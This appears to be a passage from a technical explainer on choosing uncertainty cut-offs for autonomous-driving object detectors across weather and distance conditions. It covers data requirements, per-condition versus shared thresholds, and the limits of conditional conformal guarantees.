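The indicator separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but its values were lower on KITTI. The median spatial uncertainty of a correct detection was 0.12 on KITTI and 0.23 on nuScenes, so a cut-off chosen on nuScenes was too lenient on KITTI. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections there, compared with 8% on nuScenes. Developers can correct such a shift by choosing a new cut-off. But if wrong detections become more common, a new cut-off can restore the limit only by also discarding more correct detections.

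Rain may not have caused the change that Patel and Jung measured. They had only 24 rainy scenes, which also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. The labels did not distinguish falling rain from a wet road.

### Counting recordings instead of frames

Consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position, so they are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one unit, only 5 of the 240 tests were conclusive, all of them passes on nuScenes at the exploratory 10% limit.

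The zero-failure bound used for crash-free driving explains why. The following numbers are minimums for recordings without a single accepted wrong detection.

| Limit | Recordings to choose a cut-off | Recordings to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

The test needs more recordings because the allowed probability of a wrong pass is half as large. These recordings must be separate from those used to choose the cut-off, so a 1% limit takes at least 667 recordings per condition in total. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes and KITTI's has 45 drives. For rain, only 9 to 12 scenes each were available for choosing the cut-off and for testing it.

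At 20 seconds each, 667 nuScenes scenes would last less than four hours, but finding 667 sufficiently different occasions when it rains is difficult. Scenes cut from the same drive share the car, the day and the weather, so even a scene may be too small to count as an independent unit.

The failures found by counting frames are still informative. In another run, Patel and Jung kept each recording entirely within one part of the data but continued to count frames. Every move that had failed on at least four of the five splits did so again, so the failures do not depend on having nearly identical frames in both parts. But a few unusual recordings could have produced them, and the stated 95% confidence does not apply.

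### Cameras, scans and videos

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, which describes work in progress on cameras, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) also report failures. They allowed at most 20% of objects to be missed on average. In photographs taken in bad weather, a single cut-off for all conditions missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate cut-offs for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the figure at about 19% in each.

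In another dataset, a cut-off set on clear-day images missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate cut-offs brought the miss rate back to 20%, but they produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, more than a planner can brake for. This camera detector met a limit on missed objects by reporting false ones, the reverse of the lidar detectors, which had met a limit on false objects by discarding real ones. Moving a cut-off trades one error for the other, so a detector can meet a limit on one of them and still be useless.

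Thresholds can also fail to transfer between sets of medical images. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) describes thresholds that limited how much of each organ a program missed in one set of scans. On another set, the program stayed within a 10% limit for only three of twelve organs without marking everything as part of the organ.

A cut-off can also hold when conditions change. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tests the same model with 18 frames of each video and with only six. With a cut-off chosen for 18 frames, the error rate was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with six. The model answered 64% of the questions with 18 frames and 54% with six, apparently because it was more uncertain when it had fewer frames. A good uncertainty indicator should respond to fog in the same way. But the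 error rates come from only about 18 and 15 wrong answers, too few to rule out a real difference.

### A cut-off for each condition or one for all

One remedy is to choose a separate cut-off for each condition. The vehicle then has to recognise the condition while driving. Distance is easy to determine because each detection includes a position, but recognising rain requires a sensor or a classifier, which can be wrong.

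These mistakes add to the error rate. Suppose the rain cut-off leads to 10% wrong detections in rain and the clear-weather cut-off leads to 17%. If the vehicle fails to recognise rain in one rainy frame out of ten, the average is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 17% = 10.7%

To stay within a 10% limit, the developers would have to choose a rain cut-off with an error rate of at most 9.2%. If the unrecognised frames were also the most difficult ones, with 40% of their accepted detections wrong, that rate could be at most 6.7%. Testing the recogniser and the detector separately would not reveal this overlap.

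Taylor and colleagues' programs for estimating the weather from camera images could not isolate fog, the condition in which the single cut-off had failed. They now propose a rule that does not use weather labels. It estimates the probability that each detection is real and keeps the detection if that probability is high enough for the chosen balance between misses and false alarms. However, moving to a new condition was still a problem, because the estimates were too low in fog. Of the fog detections with estimated probabilities near the 9.1% cut-off, 17% were real.

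The other remedy is a common cut-off that passes the selection test separately in every condition, so the vehicle does not need to detect whether it is raining. This cut-off also holds for any mix of the listed conditions, because the average risk cannot exceed the highest risk in any one of them, provided that each condition in service resembles the data recorded for it. A cut-off chosen on pooled data may not hold for every mix, as the failure in fog shows.

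A cut-off shared across conditions must be strict enough for the hardest one. When Patel and Jung tried a single cut-off for near and far distances, it was never judged "not applicable", but it discarded more correct detections nearby than a cut-off chosen for near distance. A car using the shared cut-off could therefore brake late for vehicles that its detector had correctly identified.

Both remedies require enough independent recordings from every condition, so neither reduces the amount of data needed. There are more conditions to cover if noise tolerance also depends on the driving task, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest. To set a common cut-off, Patel and Jung also divide the permitted error probability, δ, among the conditions. With ten conditions, this would raise the minimum number of recordings needed to choose a cut-off at the 1% limit from 299 to 528 per condition. A result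 in *Learn then Test* makes the division unnecessary. If a candidate cut-off has to pass in every condition, developers can judge it by its largest p-value and keep δ at 5%.

Developers can combine the remedies. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for language models, uses a separate cut-off for each kind of input it recognises and a stricter one for inputs it does not. A detected change can therefore only make the model more cautious. A vehicle could similarly use a common cut-off for general use and more permissive ones where recognition is reliable, such as for nearby cars. It could still apply too permissive a cut-off if it misclassified an unfamiliar condition as a familiar one.

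### Why no method can cover every input

Developers could avoid both remedies if a method guaranteed the error rate for every input. Mathematicians have studied such guarantees for prediction regions, such as circles computed with conformal inference around a pedestrian's expected position. An ordinary 90% guarantee means that the circle contains the pedestrian's actual position 90% of the time on average across inputs, whereas a guarantee for each input would require 90% for every combination of light, distance and street.

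Vovk and, independently, Lei and Wasserman showed that a prediction method cannot usefully guarantee its error rate for each exact combination of inputs without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, an exact combination will almost never have occurred before, and the data cannot rule out that the model behaves differently there. A method that protects against every such possibility has to produce prediction regions of infinite expected size.

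Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether it would help to require the guarantee only for every group of inputs that makes up at least a share s of the total, instead of for every input. A crude way to achieve this is to keep the overall error rate at or below α × s. The error rate in any such group is then at most α, even if all the errors fall in that group. With this method, 90% coverage in every group with a share of at least 1% requires 99.9% coverage overall. If the prediction errors are normally distributed, the margin on each side of a prediction is then twice what it would be for 90% overall coverage.

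Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this without assumptions about the distribution. The difficulty comes from having to protect every possible group, including arbitrary collections of unrelated moments. Engineers can do better if they can show that similar inputs produce similar errors.

Guarantees remain possible for groups that developers name in advance. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, provide a method that also works when groups overlap. For each group G, its basic version guarantees that

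1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + k / ((n + 1) × P(G))

where k is the number of groups, n is the number of independent calibration examples and P(G) is the group's share. With three groups and 10,000 examples, coverage in work zones with a 1% share would be between 90% and 93%. With 1,000 examples, the upper bound exceeds 100%. The promise of at least 90% still holds, but nothing prevents the regions from being far larger than necessary. A randomised version achieves exactly 90% coverage in each group on average, whatever the sample size.

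The guarantee also still holds after some changes in operating conditions. If the share of rainy scenes doubles, coverage in rain remains at least 90%, provided that the rainy scenes themselves stay the same. The guarantee no longer applies if the detector is retrained.

The method of Gibbs and colleagues defines groups by what the system observes. If a classifier decides whether it is raining, the guarantee applies to frames that the classifier labels as rain, and the rainy frames it misses count towards another group. Guaranteeing 90% coverage in rain also doesn't guarantee 90% in rain at night, unless developers define that combination as a group too.

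### Testing whether an adaptive threshold is safe

Developers could compare a vehicle that changes its cut-off with the weather to one that uses a common cut-off, on the same recordings. They would fix the conditions and the limits on both false and missed objects before seeing the results. People who do not know the vehicle's weather estimate would label the weather in each recording, so that errors in recognizing the weather counted against the adaptive system. Each condition would need at least 368 independent recordings for testing at a 1% limit, in addition to those used to choose the cut-offs.

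Better estimates of the dependence between frames might reduce this number. For an average over m equally related frames, each recording is worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent frames, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in two of its frames. A nuScenes scene has about 40 labelled frames. If ρ were 0.2, it would be worth about 4.5 independent frames, and some 80 scenes could replace the 368. If ρ were close to 1, the full number would still be necessary. Patel and Jung plan to estimate this dependence and to study cut-offs that adapt during operation.

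A successful test would show that the adaptive system stays within both limits in every listed condition and passes on more real cars than the common cut-off. Developers would still have to connect these error rates to a crash rate. They would also need to include recordings in which the weather changes, because a system that handles steady rain may keep its clear-weather cut-off for the first minute of a shower. If the common cut-off passed on almost as many cars, developers would have little reason to accept the extra risk of misjudging the weather.
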